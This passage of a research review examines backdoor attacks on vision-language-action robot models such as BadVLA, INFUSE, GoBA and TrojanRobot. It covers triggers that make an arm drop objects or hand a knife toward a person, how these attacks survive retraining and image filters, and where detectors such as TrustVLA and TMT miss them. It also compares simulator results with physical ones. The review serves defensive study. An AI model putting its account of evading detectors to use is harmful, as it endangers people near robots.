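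The repair would probably have to change several parts of the network. *VLA-Forget* (2026), a method for making VLA models unlearn unwanted behaviour, distinguishes between what the vision network has memorised, how the projector links images to language, and which movements the language model tends to produce. INFUSE trains all three parts. Editing only the vision network may hide the trigger but leave the model able to produce the harmful movement in response to another cue, and editing only the language model may preserve the harmful visual association. However, *VLA-Forget* starts from a request that names what the model should forget, and the owner of a backdoored robot may not know what that is.

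### Lasting until the end of a task

A backdoor that survives retraining must also keep working until the task ends. Huang and colleagues split the attacker's task into approaching the trigger object, grasping it, lifting it, releasing it and leaving it stable on the plate. Their attack on OpenVLA-OFT in LIBERO-Spatial reached the release in 90.2% of triggered episodes and a stable placement in 86.4%. The success rate of their version of BackdoorVLA, also trained with 1% poisoned data, fell 45 percentage points between release and stable placement, so it mostly failed late in the task, as GoBA had.

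Across four models, the attacker's task succeeded in 68.6% of episodes on LIBERO-Long, compared with about 80% to 83% on the other suites. Although the user's tasks in LIBERO-Long were long, the attacker's task was still to pick up a single object and put it on a plate. The lower rate is therefore little evidence of whether a backdoor could direct a long sequence of actions.

A long task may even help an attacker who only wants the user to fail, because one mistake anywhere can be enough. INFUSE's ASR on the same suite was 91.3%, only slightly below its average. Neither study repeated the stage-by-stage count after clean fine-tuning. Doing so would show whether retraining first damages the approach or the finer movements at the end.

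### When the model is hosted by someone else

In the version of TrojanRobot that uses GPT-4o, the backdoor is a hidden prompt that works only while the attacker can reach the GPT-4o service and the model follows the prompt. An update could make the model worse at spotting a yellow CD or more likely to refuse the instruction, but it could also make the attack more reliable. Wang and colleagues did not test the same prompt before and after an update.

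The UR3e trials partly test the effect of updating the object finder, since they used both Qwen-vl-max and a later version of it. With the later version, none of the three GPT-4o attacks lost more than about seven points, while the robot's success rate without a backdoor fell by nine. The attacks therefore held up about as well as the robot's normal performance, which would be expected because the backdoor module only rewrites names and the object finder still locates the objects.

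A model update can also stop the robot from working first, as an update to GPT-4-turbo may have done during the team's simulator experiments. A customer might then rebuild the policy and remove the poisoned module without suspecting a backdoor.

Retirement of the model is a more definite threat to the attack. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and OpenAI's strongest public model in December 2026 is GPT-6.2 Astra. If the provider withdraws the model that the module calls, the module stops returning names and the robot may stop too, which would draw an engineer's attention to the component the attacker wants overlooked. Asking for a fixed, dated version of a model protects against unannounced changes, but not against withdrawal.

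An attacker who runs the module on his own server can avoid this by switching to another model. Switching should not be difficult, because the prompt is in ordinary English and Wang and colleagues chose their triggers by testing several VLMs on photographs. He can also change the trigger or the target without touching the robot. But he has to keep the server running and pay for the model, and the owner can end the attack by disconnecting the module. A backdoor in downloaded weights needs no upkeep and would still work if the robot were disconnected from the internet.

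## Whether users, routine tests and detectors notice

Most backdoors depend on going unnoticed, because an owner who suspects nothing has no reason to retrain a model or disconnect a module. Papers often call these attacks stealthy, which can mean that the robot does its ordinary work as well as before, that the trigger looks as if it belongs in the scene, that the backdoor seldom activates by mistake, that the arm takes no longer than usual, or that its movements look normal. Nearly every study measures ordinary performance, but studies measure the other properties only occasionally and often assert them without measurements.

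### Routine tests

*Robot Collapse* argues that a poisoned service could "pass clean-task validation", meaning the tests a customer runs before putting a robot to work. Such tests contain the trigger only by accident, so whether the service passes depends on how much the module lowers performance without the trigger. On the UR3e, the average clean success rate fell from 0.59 to 0.50 under the permutation attack. Wang and colleagues report no fall under the stagnation and intentional attacks, although they may have reused the untampered robot's figures for both.

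Chance could easily hide a nine-point fall. Suppose a tester compares the robot with and without the module. A rule of thumb gives the number of trials needed on each side for an 80% chance of detecting the difference:

$$n \approx \frac{16\,\bar p\,(1-\bar p)}{d^2}$$

Here $\bar p$ is the average of the two success rates and $d$ is the gap between them. For a fall from 0.59 to 0.50, $n$ is about 490 trials on each side. At two minutes a trial, the comparison would take more than 30 hours. The larger fall with Qwen-vl-max as the finder, from 0.89 to 0.72, would still need about 87 trials on each side.

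An engineer who adds the module to a working robot might notice much sooner, because the failures look consistent. With Qwen-vl-max, the robot completed 16 of the 18 tasks in every run without the module and 13 in every run with it. The same few instructions probably failed each time, and repeating them with the module unplugged would show that it was the cause. A customer who buys the robot with the module already inside has no earlier results for comparison.

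### Mistaking a blue bin for a blue block

The permutation attack's trigger was a blue block, and GPT-4o sometimes mistook a blue bin or umbrella for it. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the matching colour but do not say how often it happened. Three of their eighteen instructions involve a bin and one involves an umbrella, so such mistakes could account for all three tasks that the robot with Qwen-vl-max lost.

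GPT-4o made no errors on trigger-free photographs of the eighteen task scenes, which weakens that explanation. For it to hold, the confusion must have arisen in other scenes, or in live ones that looked slightly different. With only eighteen scenes tested, the true rate of false activation could still be as high as about 18%.

A false activation, in which something other than the trigger sets off the backdoor, is worse for the attacker than an ordinary failure because an engineer may be able to reproduce it. The arm picks up the wrong object cleanly, and may do so again whenever the item that set it off, such as a blue bin, is in view. A rarer trigger lowers this risk, but a rare object is also more likely to attract attention when someone puts it on the table.

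### One extra second

For the instruction "Put the rubbish in the bin", the untampered UR3e took 9.81 seconds, and the robot with the GPT-4o module took 10.85 when no trigger was present. The delay of about a second probably comes from three extra language model calls, one for the module and two to rewrite the text on either side of it.

With the trigger in view, the same task took 10.73 seconds under the permutation attack, 10.36 under the intentional attack and 9.90 under the stagnation attack. The stagnation time is close to the untampered robot's, perhaps because not travelling to the bin saves about as much time as the extra calls add.

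Wang and colleagues timed only this task and report neither the number of runs nor the spread between them. A person at home would hardly notice one extra second in ten, especially if the planner is a hosted model whose response time already varies. A factory that records cycle times could notice an 11% increase within a day, though someone would still have to look for the cause.

### What people would see

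Wang and colleagues write that their triggers keep "a high level of stealth" because they are common items, and support this with videos of the robot. Neither they nor the three papers on detectors discussed below report a test in which people looked at the table or watched the arm and said whether anything seemed wrong. Such a test would be easy to run. Observers could watch a mixture of successful attacks and ordinary failures, without knowing which was which, and try to tell them apart.

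Whether a trigger object looks ordinary also depends on where it is. A blue block is unremarkable among toy blocks, and so is a pen on most desks. A yellow CD would be odd in a kitchen in 2026, and any loose object in a well-run factory cell might lead someone to stop the line.

The results of such a test would probably differ a good deal between attacks. Anyone nearby would notice an arm reaching for a person. The stagnation attack looks like a missed grasp, and the untampered UR3e failed 41% of its tasks on average, so its users would be used to seeing objects left in place.

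The available measurements of motion come from instruments, not observers. FlowHijack's training term kept the arm's speed near normal in a simulator. Syeda and Elmahallawy found that STRIP, a standard detector, missed their three switchable backdoors in SmolVLA, while a check for shifts in the robot's actions flagged them all. A wrong action can also consist entirely of normal movements. When GoBA's trigger makes the arm pick up the wrong box, its reach, grip and release may look normal, and only someone who knows the instruction can tell that the task is wrong.

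### Why image filters fail

A common defence against visual triggers is to alter every camera image slightly before the model receives it, to try to disrupt the trigger. Wang and colleagues tested strong JPEG compression, random noise, blur, and an elastic transform, which warps the picture. They used still photographs from the UR3e's camera, with no arm moving. The table gives the share of triggered photographs for which the module still returned the attacker's list.

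| Module | No filter | JPEG | Noise | Blur | Warping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | 31% | 33% | 37% | 33% | 33% |
| GPT-4o, permutation | 78% | 78% | 78% | 78% | 78% |
| GPT-4o, stagnation | 78% | 72% | 72% | 78% | 74% |
| GPT-4o, intentional | 100% | 100% | 98% | 98% | 91% |

Most of these changes amount to no more than one photograph in eighteen. The exception was warping, which had a larger effect on the intentional attack, possibly because it changes a CD's round outline.

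These filters remove fine detail. JPEG compression divides an image into small squares and discards the rapid variations within each square, but roughly keeps its average colour. Blur replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbours. Either can erase a faint pattern that alternates from pixel to pixel. A CD covers many squares, so its colour and outline survive.

Noise fails for a related reason. The researchers added noise with a standard deviation of 0.18, presumably on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), which makes a picture look very grainy. But independent errors largely cancel over an area. The error in the average colour of $n$ pixels is $0.18/\sqrt{n}$. A CD 50 pixels wide covers about 2,000 pixels, so the error in its average colour is only about 0.004. A vision model does more than average colours, but it too combines information from many pixels.

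A stronger filter would not solve the problem. The module recognises the CD the same way the finder recognises a lid or a bottle cap, so a filter that hides the CD will tend to hide those objects too. Noise already harmed ordinary work more than it weakened the attack, cutting the fine-tuned module's accuracy on clean photographs from 85% to 78%.

Fu and colleagues got a similar result with complete simulated tasks. Under BadVLA, the robot failed all 2,000 triggered episodes with JPEG compression and all 2,000 with noise, and INFUSE was equally resistant to both. Noise also reduced BadVLA's success rate on LIBERO-10 without the trigger from 94% to 85%. A plain patch defeats these filters, so the trigger doesn't need to be a real object.

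### Painting over the trigger

A more selective defence finds the suspicious part of the image and repaints only that. Li, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *When Attention Betrays*, describe a system called Bera that does this while the robot is running. It first learns what the model's internal representations of image patches look like in successful, trigger-free runs, recording their mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. For each new patch $b$ it then computes

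$$s = (b-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(b-\mu)$$

which is a squared distance from the mean, adjusted for how much normal patches vary in each direction. Bera removes a patch only if this distance is unusually large and the deeper layers of the network also give the patch unusual weight. A separate decoder fills the gap using the rest of the image, and the policy acts on the repaired picture.

Li and colleagues tested Bera mainly on a physical two-armed desktop robot with four tasks: grasping a can, lifting a cube, pulling out a tissue and shaking hands. They trained the backdoored models to make unsafe movements, such as hitting a teddy bear or the table. Bera reduced the attack success rate from 90% to 97% without the defence to 3% to 7% on OpenVLA and 3% to 13% on a second model, DexGraspVLA. When the trigger was absent, task success fell by at most one trial in thirty on any task.

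Stopping the attack did not always let the robot finish the user's task. On DexGraspVLA, it did so in only 89 of 120 triggered trials (74%). The main tests also used a trigger that was easy to find, a checkerboard covering a tenth of the camera's view. A red bottle cap, which suited the scene better, was harder to remove. This is a serious limitation because an attacker who wanted to avoid notice would choose the bottle cap.

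TrustVLA, by an overlapping team, repairs images in a similar way but has a more elaborate alarm. At each layer of the network it uses the representation of an image patch to calculate scores for all $V$ words, or tokens, in the model's vocabulary. If $E$ is the sum of the exponentials of those scores, the patch's uncertainty is

$$\text{EU} = \frac{V}{E+2V}$$

This approaches a half when $E$ is small and zero when $E$ is large. In an ordinary scene, uncertainty varies from patch to patch, but the triggers in BadVLA and INFUSE made it nearly uniform. TrustVLA combines this uniformity with two related signs and compares the total score with a threshold set on clean runs. After an alarm, it looks for a small region, at most about 6% of the image, that brings the score back to normal when masked. If it finds one, it repaints that region. Otherwise, it signals that the robot should stop.

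Fu and colleagues report that the detector TrustVLA raised no false alarms in 2,000 clean simulated episodes for either attack, BadVLA or INFUSE. It detected 1,989 of 2,000 triggered episodes under BadVLA and all 2,000 under INFUSE. It also detected all 100 triggered episodes when the researchers trained BadVLA to imitate the normal pattern, although a determined attacker might find a better disguise. On clean runs, monitoring added about 6 to 21 milliseconds to each query, while the policy itself took just over 100 milliseconds.

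On a physical Piper X arm, TrustVLA restored most of the success lost to the trigger. With the defence running and the trigger in view, the robot collected the strawberries in 15 of 30 trials and stacked the blocks in 24, compared with 17 and 28 with neither the trigger nor the defence. The paper does not report how the arm performed with the defence running and no trigger in view, so the false-alarm rate on hardware is unknown.

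Both systems need access to the model's internal representations and a visual trigger that they can remove without removing something the task requires. If the trigger were the mug the user wanted moved, painting over it would ruin the task. They would have nothing to paint over if the trigger were only a word or a starting pose.

### TMT and tasks the detector has not seen

The false-alarm figures for TrustVLA come from the task suites used to set its threshold. A household robot will keep getting new tasks, and a detector could mistake any unfamiliar scene for an attack. *TMT* tests whether its detector, also called TMT, makes this mistake. The detector learns from trigger-free runs of the suspect policy. It needs no clean copy of the model and no example of the trigger, but someone has to be sure that the trigger never appears in those runs.

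TMT uses two signals. For the first, the researchers take the tokens $X$ that enter the network, which represent parts of the image and words of the instruction, and mix them with random noise $\epsilon$. They train a small network $f$ to predict $\epsilon - X$ from the mixture. When the mixture contains no noise at all, $f$ cannot know what $\epsilon$ would have been. Since the noise averages zero, the best answer is $-X$, and the score measures how far $f$ is from giving it:

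$$s = \frac{\lVert X + f(X)\rVert^2}{Nd}$$

There are $N$ tokens of $d$ numbers each. The score is low for inputs like those in the training runs and higher for unfamiliar ones. The network also receives a summary of the previous query, because what is normal depends on the stage of the task.

The second signal is the error of another network, which learns to predict how each layer of the policy normally changes the tokens. A large error suggests that the policy is processing the scene in an unusual way. TMT monitors one such change, between two neighbouring layers, and raises an alarm if either signal exceeds its threshold.

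The researchers trained TMT on three LIBERO-10 tasks and tested it on others. They compared it with several detectors, adapting them to robots where necessary. STRIP, from image classification, measures how much the output varies when the input is disturbed. ReDiffuser and RND test for any departure from normal runs. Each cell of the table gives the share of triggered runs that the detector flagged, then the share of trigger-free runs that it wrongly flagged.

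| Detector | BadVLA | GoBA | DropVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| TMT | 100% / 0.6% | 83.4% / 8.6% | 73.6% / 0% |
| TrustVLA | 100% / 0.6% | 18.0% / 50.9% | 0.4% / 0.4% |
| ReDiffuser | 100% / 4.0% | 15.1% / 0.3% | 22.8% / 0% |
| STRIP | 22.6% / 0% | 4.0% / 0% | 0.8% / 2.0% |
| RND | 1.4% / 8.6% | 0.6% / 37.4% | 16.8% / 30.4% |

TrustVLA detected BadVLA very well but did worse on the other attacks. It detected only 18.6% of GoBA's triggered runs even when it had clean examples of every task, so unfamiliar tasks are not the main reason for the gap. BadVLA's training is designed to push the features of triggered scenes far from normal, which probably makes the attack unusually easy to detect. GoBA instead trains the network to pick up a certain box, which the network may process much like any other object.

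TMT can use its second signal only after the first has flagged a triggered run on a familiar task, because only then does it choose which layers to watch. The trigger must therefore have appeared at least once already. On new tasks, the first signal alone detected 0.6% of GoBA's runs and 15.2% of DropVLA's, so nearly all of TMT's protection against these two attacks on new tasks depends on an earlier incident. TMT would probably catch that incident, since the first signal detected at least 95% of triggered runs on familiar tasks, but an attacker could avoid this by keeping the trigger away from familiar tasks.

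An alarm can also come too late. Under the DropVLA attack, TMT's first alarm came an average of 5.7 queries after the trigger appeared. DropVLA aims to open the gripper almost immediately, so by then the arm may already have dropped what it was holding.

A false-alarm rate of 8.6% is more troublesome than it sounds, because triggers are rare. If one run in a thousand contains GoBA's trigger, the share of alarms that are genuine is

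$$\frac{0.834\times 0.001}{0.834\times 0.001+0.086\times 0.999}\approx 1\%$$

On a robot doing 200 tasks a day, TMT would raise about 17 false alarms, enough that the owner would probably switch the detector off. False alarms were much rarer with two other models under the same attack. TMT detected 87.7% of triggered runs on π0.5 with no false alarms, and 83.3% on VLA-Adapter with a false-alarm rate of 0.7%.

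The researchers also tested TMT on hardware, running π0.5 on a WidowX AI arm with an aubergine as the trigger. In one demonstration, the arm was told to put a carrot in a pot but picked up a knife when the aubergine was present. After training on two tasks, TMT detected every triggered run on two other tasks and raised no false alarms. The rates suggest there were 60 trigger-free runs, so the true false-alarm rate could still be about 6%.

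RND did equally well in this test. It uses the robot's state, without the camera image or the model's internal representations, and in the simulator it had detected none of GoBA's runs on π0.5. The physical test was therefore probably easy, perhaps because reaching for the knife took the arm somewhere it did not normally go. The test shows that TMT can run on a real arm but gives little reason to prefer it to a much simpler detector. TrustVLA, adapted by the same researchers, detected none of the triggered runs.

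### Checking the messages in a modular policy

None of these three systems suits the robot that TrojanRobot attacks, because they inspect the network that produces the movements. TrojanRobot leaves the planner and finder unaltered and can keep its own model on a remote server. But the parts of a modular policy pass readable text to each other, which makes some simpler checks possible.

The most direct check is to record the object names that the planner sends and compare them with the names that reach the finder. The comparison has to include the order of the names, because the permutation attack changes only that. The table shows what several checks should catch when an instruction has two objects. The entries follow from the design of the attacks and are not experimental results.

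| Check | Permutation | Stagnation | Intentional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same names, in any order | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| Same names, in the same order | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| A second finder, given the planner's names | Caught if it locates both objects | Caught if it locates both objects | Caught if it locates both objects |
| Limits on force and workspace | Caught only if the arm exceeds a limit | Missed | Caught only if the arm exceeds a limit |

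Wang and colleagues tested none of these. Their six defences were the four image filters, further fine-tuning and pruning.

Comparing names works perfectly only if the module is not supposed to change them. In one cover story in *Robot Collapse*, the supplier claims to improve the wording of requests, so "rubbish" might legitimately become "crumpled paper" and a strict comparison would raise constant false alarms. A language model could check whether the new words mean the same thing, and it should still detect that the knife and the human have changed places.

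The customer could also send the module the same list twice, once with the camera image and once with a blank one. A module that only copies names should return the same answer both times, and the blank image contains no trigger, so a different answer would suggest a backdoor. This check needs no access to the module's weights or prompt. It would be less useful for a module meant to use the image, because its answers would differ even without a backdoor.

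A supplier that provides both the finder and the module can hide the altered names inside a single service. *Robot Collapse* describes a warehouse or laboratory that outsources the whole job of locating objects. The customer then receives only positions, but can check them against those from an independent finder given the planner's original names. Ordinary errors would cause false alarms in this check. The UR3e completed 89% of its tasks with Qwen-vl-max and 80% with the later version. If every failure came from the finder and the two finders made independent errors, they would disagree on up to 29% of normal tasks. The real figure would probably be lower, since related models tend to make the same mistakes. The check would be nearly useless with OWLv2 as the second finder.

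### Provenance and physical limits

A digital signature can show where a module came from, but a dishonest supplier can sign a poisoned module. Records of origin are still useful after an incident because they show which other robots contain the same module. For the GPT-4o version, these records would have to cover the remote service and its hidden prompt, which the customer normally cannot inspect.

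Unlike detectors, limits on force, speed and workspace do not depend on recognising an attack. The arm's controller can enforce them separately from the software that chooses the movements. If the controller keeps the arm out of the area where people stand, a swapped instruction cannot make it grasp at them, whichever component was poisoned.

A useful robot sometimes has to do what the limit forbids. "Give the knife to the human" requires the arm to approach a person while holding a blade, which can injure someone with little force. The owner could require confirmation before any handover or ban sharp objects, but would lose some of the eighteen tasks. Limits also don't stop wrong actions that are physically mild, such as taking the knife to the cup or releasing it where it was.

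## How well simulator results predict physical ones

Several of the attack studies report separate rates for a simulator and a physical arm, which the table shows side by side. Clean success is the tampered robot's success rate when the trigger is absent, with the simulator's figure first.

| Attack | Counted as success | ASR, simulator | ASR, arm | Clean success | Triggered trials on arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
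| Wang and colleagues, fine-tuned module | Attacker's action | 38% | 17% | 82% / 53% | 216 |
| Same, permutation | Attacker's action | 86% | 35% | 86% / 50% | 216 |
| Same, stagnation | Attacker's action | 86% | 56% | 83% / 59% | 216 |
| Same, intentional | Attacker's action | 90% | 44% | 85% / 59% | 216 |
| *AttackVLA*, BackdoorVLA | Attacker's task | 48% | 50% | 76% / 60% | Part of 200 |
| Same, TabVLA | Arm stays still | 94% | 20% | – | Part of 200 |
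| Huang and colleagues, π0.5 | Attacker's task | 80% | 57.5% | 93% / 60% | 80 |
| Zhou, Wei and colleagues, INFUSE | User's task fails, normalised | 95% | 80% | 95% / 28% | Not stated |
| Same, BadVLA after retraining | User's task fails, normalised | 32% | 37% | 87% / 28% | Not stated |
| Guo and colleagues, starting pose | User's task fails | 86% | 94% | – / 89% | 100 per task |
| Same, BadVLA | User's task fails | 86% | 67% | – | 100 per task |
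| Same, adapted TrojanRobot | User's task fails | 85% | 56% | – | 100 per task |

The rate on the physical arm is lower than in the simulator in nine of the twelve rows and higher in three, with changes ranging from a fall of 74 points to a rise of 8. The average of these changes would not isolate the simulator gap, because in almost every row something else differs between the two tests as well.

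### What else changes between the two settings

In most of these studies, the researchers trained separate models for the simulator and the physical arm, one on simulated demonstrations and the other on recordings from the arm, so the comparison tests the attack method rather than a particular backdoored network. The exception is INFUSE, whose poisoned base model was apparently trained on simulated scenes.

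The triggers often differ between simulation and hardware too. TabVLA changed its trigger from a dot to a cube, and BackdoorVLA used a popcorn container in simulation and a blue cube on the physical arm. Huang and colleagues replaced their optimised trigger object with a blue cup. BackdoorVLA's physical test also had only one user task, compared with forty in LIBERO.

The TrojanRobot rows are the hardest to interpret. One of the four "simulated policies" is Visual Programming, which Wang and colleagues tested without a robot, on tasks such as answering questions about pictures and editing images. Excluding it raises the fine-tuned module's simulated ASR from 38% to 49%. The physical averages also depend heavily on the object finder. The intentional attack succeeded 90% of the time in simulation, while on the UR3e it succeeded 83% of the time with Qwen-vl-max and 0% with MiniGPT-v2, so the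 apparent gap is 7 points with one finder and 90 with the other.

The permutation attack can affect only 14 of the 18 instructions used on the UR3e, because the other four involve a single object. This limits its success rate there to 78%. Its rate was higher than that for three of the four simulated policies, so their tasks must have included a smaller share of single-object instructions. Part of the fall from 86% in simulation to 35% on the UR3e is therefore due to the choice of instructions.

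An attack can score higher on hardware because the robot performs worse there. The adversarial patch in *AttackVLA* had an untargeted ASR of 25% against π0-fast in simulation and 42.5% on the Franka. Untargeted ASR counts every failed task, and the Franka failed far more often than the simulated arm even without an attack. The normalised ASR has a similar weakness. After retraining, BadVLA's trigger lowered task success by 25 points in simulation and by only 9 on the Franka, yet its normalised ASR was 32% in simulation and 37% on the Franka.

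The three rows from Guo and colleagues are more informative because, within each setting, the attacks were tested on the same models and tasks and scored the same way. Anything that made the physical robot less reliable in general should have affected all three attacks, so the differences between them are probably better evidence than any single row.

### SIMPLER and the ranking of ordinary policies

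Predicting physical results from simulation is also difficult for robots that nobody has attacked. In *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) built SIMPLER, a set of simulated test scenes modelled on two common laboratory robots. They used these scenes to test policies that had been trained on real recordings. They aimed to rank the policies correctly and explicitly did not try to reproduce each policy's real success rate.

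To match the physical robot's movement, the researchers replayed recorded commands in the simulator and tuned the joints' stiffness and damping until the gripper followed the recorded path. They matched the scene's appearance by putting a photograph of the real room behind the simulated objects and copying real colours and textures onto the objects and the arm.

They judged the result with the Pearson correlation $r$, which is 1 when simulated and real success rates lie on a rising straight line, and with a measure of their own, the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV):

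$$\text{MMRV}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{j}\;|R_i-R_j|\cdot\mathbf{1}\big[(S_i<S_j)\neq(R_i<R_j)\big]$$

Here $R_i$ is the real success rate of policy $i$, $S_i$ is its simulated success rate, and $N$ is the number of policies. The bracket equals 1 when the simulator puts a pair of policies in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. For each policy, the formula takes the largest difference in real success rate among the wrongly ordered pairs that include it, then averages these differences over all policies. Misordering two policies with nearly equal real success rates therefore adds little to the result.

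Across six policies and three kinds of task, SIMPLER had an average MMRV of 0.056 and an $r$ of 0.924. A common, easier alternative, the policy's prediction error on held-out recordings, had an MMRV of 0.375 and an $r$ of 0.308. Randomising the look of the simulated scenes instead of matching it to the real ones raised SIMPLER's MMRV to 0.143. On the drawer tasks, combining a real background and a matched drawer with an unmatched arm ranked the policies less accurately than no matching.

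Even with everything matched, the simulated and real success rates on the drawer tasks differed by about 14 percentage points. A gap that size is acceptable for choosing between policies, but not for estimating how often an attack would work.

The TrojanRobot results are a clearer example. Suppose we treat its four versions as four policies, with $R$ as the ASR on the UR3e and $S$ as the simulated ASR. The simulators put only one pair, intentional and stagnation, in the wrong order, so MMRV is 0.06, and $r$ is 0.85. By MMRV, they did about as well as SIMPLER, yet the simulated ASRs were 1.5 to 2.5 times the physical ones. The low MMRV also depends on a small gap. Stagnation leads permutation by half a percentage point in simulation, and reversing those two would raise MMRV to 0.14.

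### Later tests of simulators

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares SIMPLER with two newer benchmarks, VLA-Arena and REALM. The researchers ran five VLA models on nine tabletop tasks, in the simulators and on a real arm, while changing the images, the layout, the wording of the instruction or the objects. They measured agreement between simulated and real results with Spearman's $\rho$, which compares only the order of the models and is 1 for identical orders and 0 for no relation. Average $\rho$ was 0.40 for SIMPLER, 0.58 for VLA-Arena and 0.70 for REALM.

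SIMPLER's strong original result did not fully hold for newer models and altered scenes. VLA-Arena's ranking of the five models matched the real-world ranking exactly when the instructions changed, but had zero correlation with it when the images changed, for example through blur or different lighting. Image changes are the most likely to affect a visual trigger. LIBERO uses the same physics engine as VLA-Arena, MuJoCo, but was not included in the comparison, so this result is only a reason for caution about LIBERO.

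These correlations are rough. With five models, chance alone gives a $\rho$ of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time. The team ran five real trials for each combination of model, task and type of change, so each real score rests on about 45 trials and has a margin of error of up to 15 percentage points.

The amount of training in the simulator also affected how closely its results matched physical ones. Fine-tuning each model on ten simulated demonstrations per task raised REALM's average from 0.70 to 0.875. With twenty, the simulator was worse at showing which changes hurt the models most than it was with no fine-tuning, probably because the models had overfitted to the simulated tasks. LIBERO backdoor studies typically train on about fifty demonstrations of each task they test, so overfitting may also make their simulator results less reliable predictors of physical ones.

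*A Sim-to-Real Integration Pipeline for Training and Deployment* (2026) notes that researchers rarely quantify the gap between simulated and physical results. To measure the part due to movement alone, its researchers replayed 200 simulated cube-pushing movements on a real Franka arm and compared the paths. The same method could help explain a failed backdoor. If an arm can replay the attacker's movement and still put the cup on the plate, the failures in the attack trials probably come from what the model saw rather than from the motors.

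### LIBERO scores under small changes

LIBERO's scores may overstate models' skill even in simulation. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, point out that its test tasks are the training tasks with slightly different starting positions. When the researchers moved the objects further, models that had scored above 90% nearly always failed. One model, told to pick up a bottle of salad dressing, reached for the bottle's usual place even after they had removed it. The model made almost the same movement when the instruction was a string of random letters. The first author of *LIBERO-PRO* also led *BadVLA*, which relies on the same benchmark.

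Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, changed one aspect of the scene at a time. These are success rates for three of their ten models, with no backdoor in any of them:

| Model | Unchanged | Camera moved | Different starting pose | Different light | Objects added or moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 1.1% | 4.1% | 4.4% | 31.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 59.7% | 37.2% | 85.8% | 77.1% |
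| π0 | 94.2% | 15.8% | 6.6% | 79.6% | 70.4% |

Newer models have overcome some of this. FlowMem, the model in *Recompose and Refine Latent Reasoning Flows for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), succeeds in 88.4% of tasks with a moved camera, but in only 36.6% from a different starting pose. *SimpleMemVLA* (2026) reports an overall success rate of 78.4% for its model, with 90.5% at the mildest level of change and 56.3% at the hardest. In *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), another such benchmark, GR00T N1.7's success rate falls from 63% to 29% as the camera shift grows.

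A backdoored model probably memorises in the same way as a clean one that reaches for where the bottle used to stand. It may reach for where the trigger cup stood during training. Some of the high targeted ASRs on LIBERO could then come from replaying a memorised movement, which would miss if the cup were moved. *DropVLA* was weaker when its trigger moved, which is consistent with this. Repeating the triggered episodes with the changes from *LIBERO-Plus* would test this with little effort before any hardware trial.

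In untargeted attacks, the trigger itself may cause the failure, rather than the backdoor. This matters most for the starting-pose trigger. Guo and colleagues used a pose that was only slightly unusual, but in *LIBERO-Plus*, changing the starting pose alone cut OpenVLA-OFT's success by 60 points. The natural control is to run an untampered model from the trigger pose.

### Ranking backdoors instead of policies

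A simulator that ranks policies well may also rank backdoors well, because a carefully matched simulator can capture how a model reacts to one visual detail, which is roughly what a trigger requires. In SIMPLER, an unfamiliar patterned table lowered success by an average of 24 points in simulation and 25 on the real robot, while a plain one lowered it by 2 and 4. One policy, Octo-Base, was also unusually sensitive to the colour of the simulated arm. When the real arm was wrapped in gift paper to check this, Octo-Base again suffered more than a competing policy.

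INFUSE beat BadVLA by a wide margin both in simulation and on the Franka, and the fine-tuned module was TrojanRobot's weakest version in both settings. Simulators may therefore be good enough to identify a weak attack.

Simulator results have been much less useful for ranking attacks that all score near the top of the scale, because their order then contains almost no information. Guo and colleagues' three attacks were within about a point of each other in LIBERO but 38 points apart on the arm. *AttackVLA* even reports a reversal, with TabVLA far ahead of BackdoorVLA in simulation and far behind it on hardware, although the two attacks use different definitions of success.

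A more basic difference is that a backdoor's score depends on the same object in every triggered trial, while a policy's score averages over many objects and scenes. If the simulator draws one cup badly, the policies' ranking may not change, but if it leaves out the reflections on a shiny CD used as the trigger, the error affects every triggered trial. Li, Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses shadows and other visual details and works only with fixed cameras, which excludes the wrist cameras many VLA models use.

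A simulator that ranks policies well would probably also separate strong backdoors from weak ones, but there is little reason to trust it further. The most direct test would be to train a backdoored policy on real recordings, run it in SIMPLER with a copy of the real trigger, and then run the same weights on the real robot. Zhou, Wei and colleagues did something close to the simulated part of this test when they retrained a poisoned SpatialVLA on real recordings from a WidowX arm and measured a normalised ASR of 91.7% in SIMPLER's scenes. However, their physical trials used a different model on a different arm. The untampered SpatialVLA also completed fewer than 30% of attempts on three of the four simulated tasks.

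### How many physical trials a comparison needs

Simulated trials are cheap enough that chance error in the simulated rate can be almost negligible. Only the physical rate $p$ then matters, and the rule of thumb used earlier for comparing two robots halves to

$$n \approx \frac{8\,p\,(1-p)}{d^2}$$

for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of $d$. If an attack works 80% of the time in simulation and 60% on the arm, about 48 triggered trials should reveal the difference. A fall from 80% to 70% needs about 170. Huang and colleagues' 80 trials were enough to detect a gap of about 16 points, and theirs was 23, so chance is an unlikely explanation for it. The different tasks and trigger remain possible ones.

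The rule assumes independent trials, so testing new arrangements of the table gives more information than repeating old ones. The order of trials also matters. *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (2026) alternated between two models on a real arm so that a change in daylight or a loosening gripper would affect both equally. With 20 trials per model and task, each rate has a margin of error of up to 22 percentage points.

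### What a convincing hardware study would need

A convincing study would use the same policy, tasks and trigger in simulation and on hardware. The red-teaming study shows that this is practical, at least for ordinary performance. It rebuilt two real bowl-grasping tasks in LIBERO, trained π0.5 on 40 simulated demonstrations of each, and ran the resulting models on a Kinova arm. Nobody seems to have done the same with a backdoored model.

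The study would also run an untampered model with the trigger object on the table, a control that a simulator cannot replace. In *LIBERO-MOR*, GR00T N1.7's success rose from 72% to 81.5% as the distractor setting became more severe. On a real Franka, by contrast, clutter combined with a moved target reduced success at pouring liquid from 86% to 72% for the model in *LabVLA* (2026), and from 88% to 70% for a competing model.

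Testing with look-alike objects would show whether the backdoor responds to the trigger or to anything blue. Varying the cameras and lighting would test the conditions that simulators reproduce least accurately. The team should report raw counts, score the attacker's chosen action separately, and repeat the trials after clean fine-tuning. The next table lists which studies have done each of these. "None found" means that none of the studies discussed here did.

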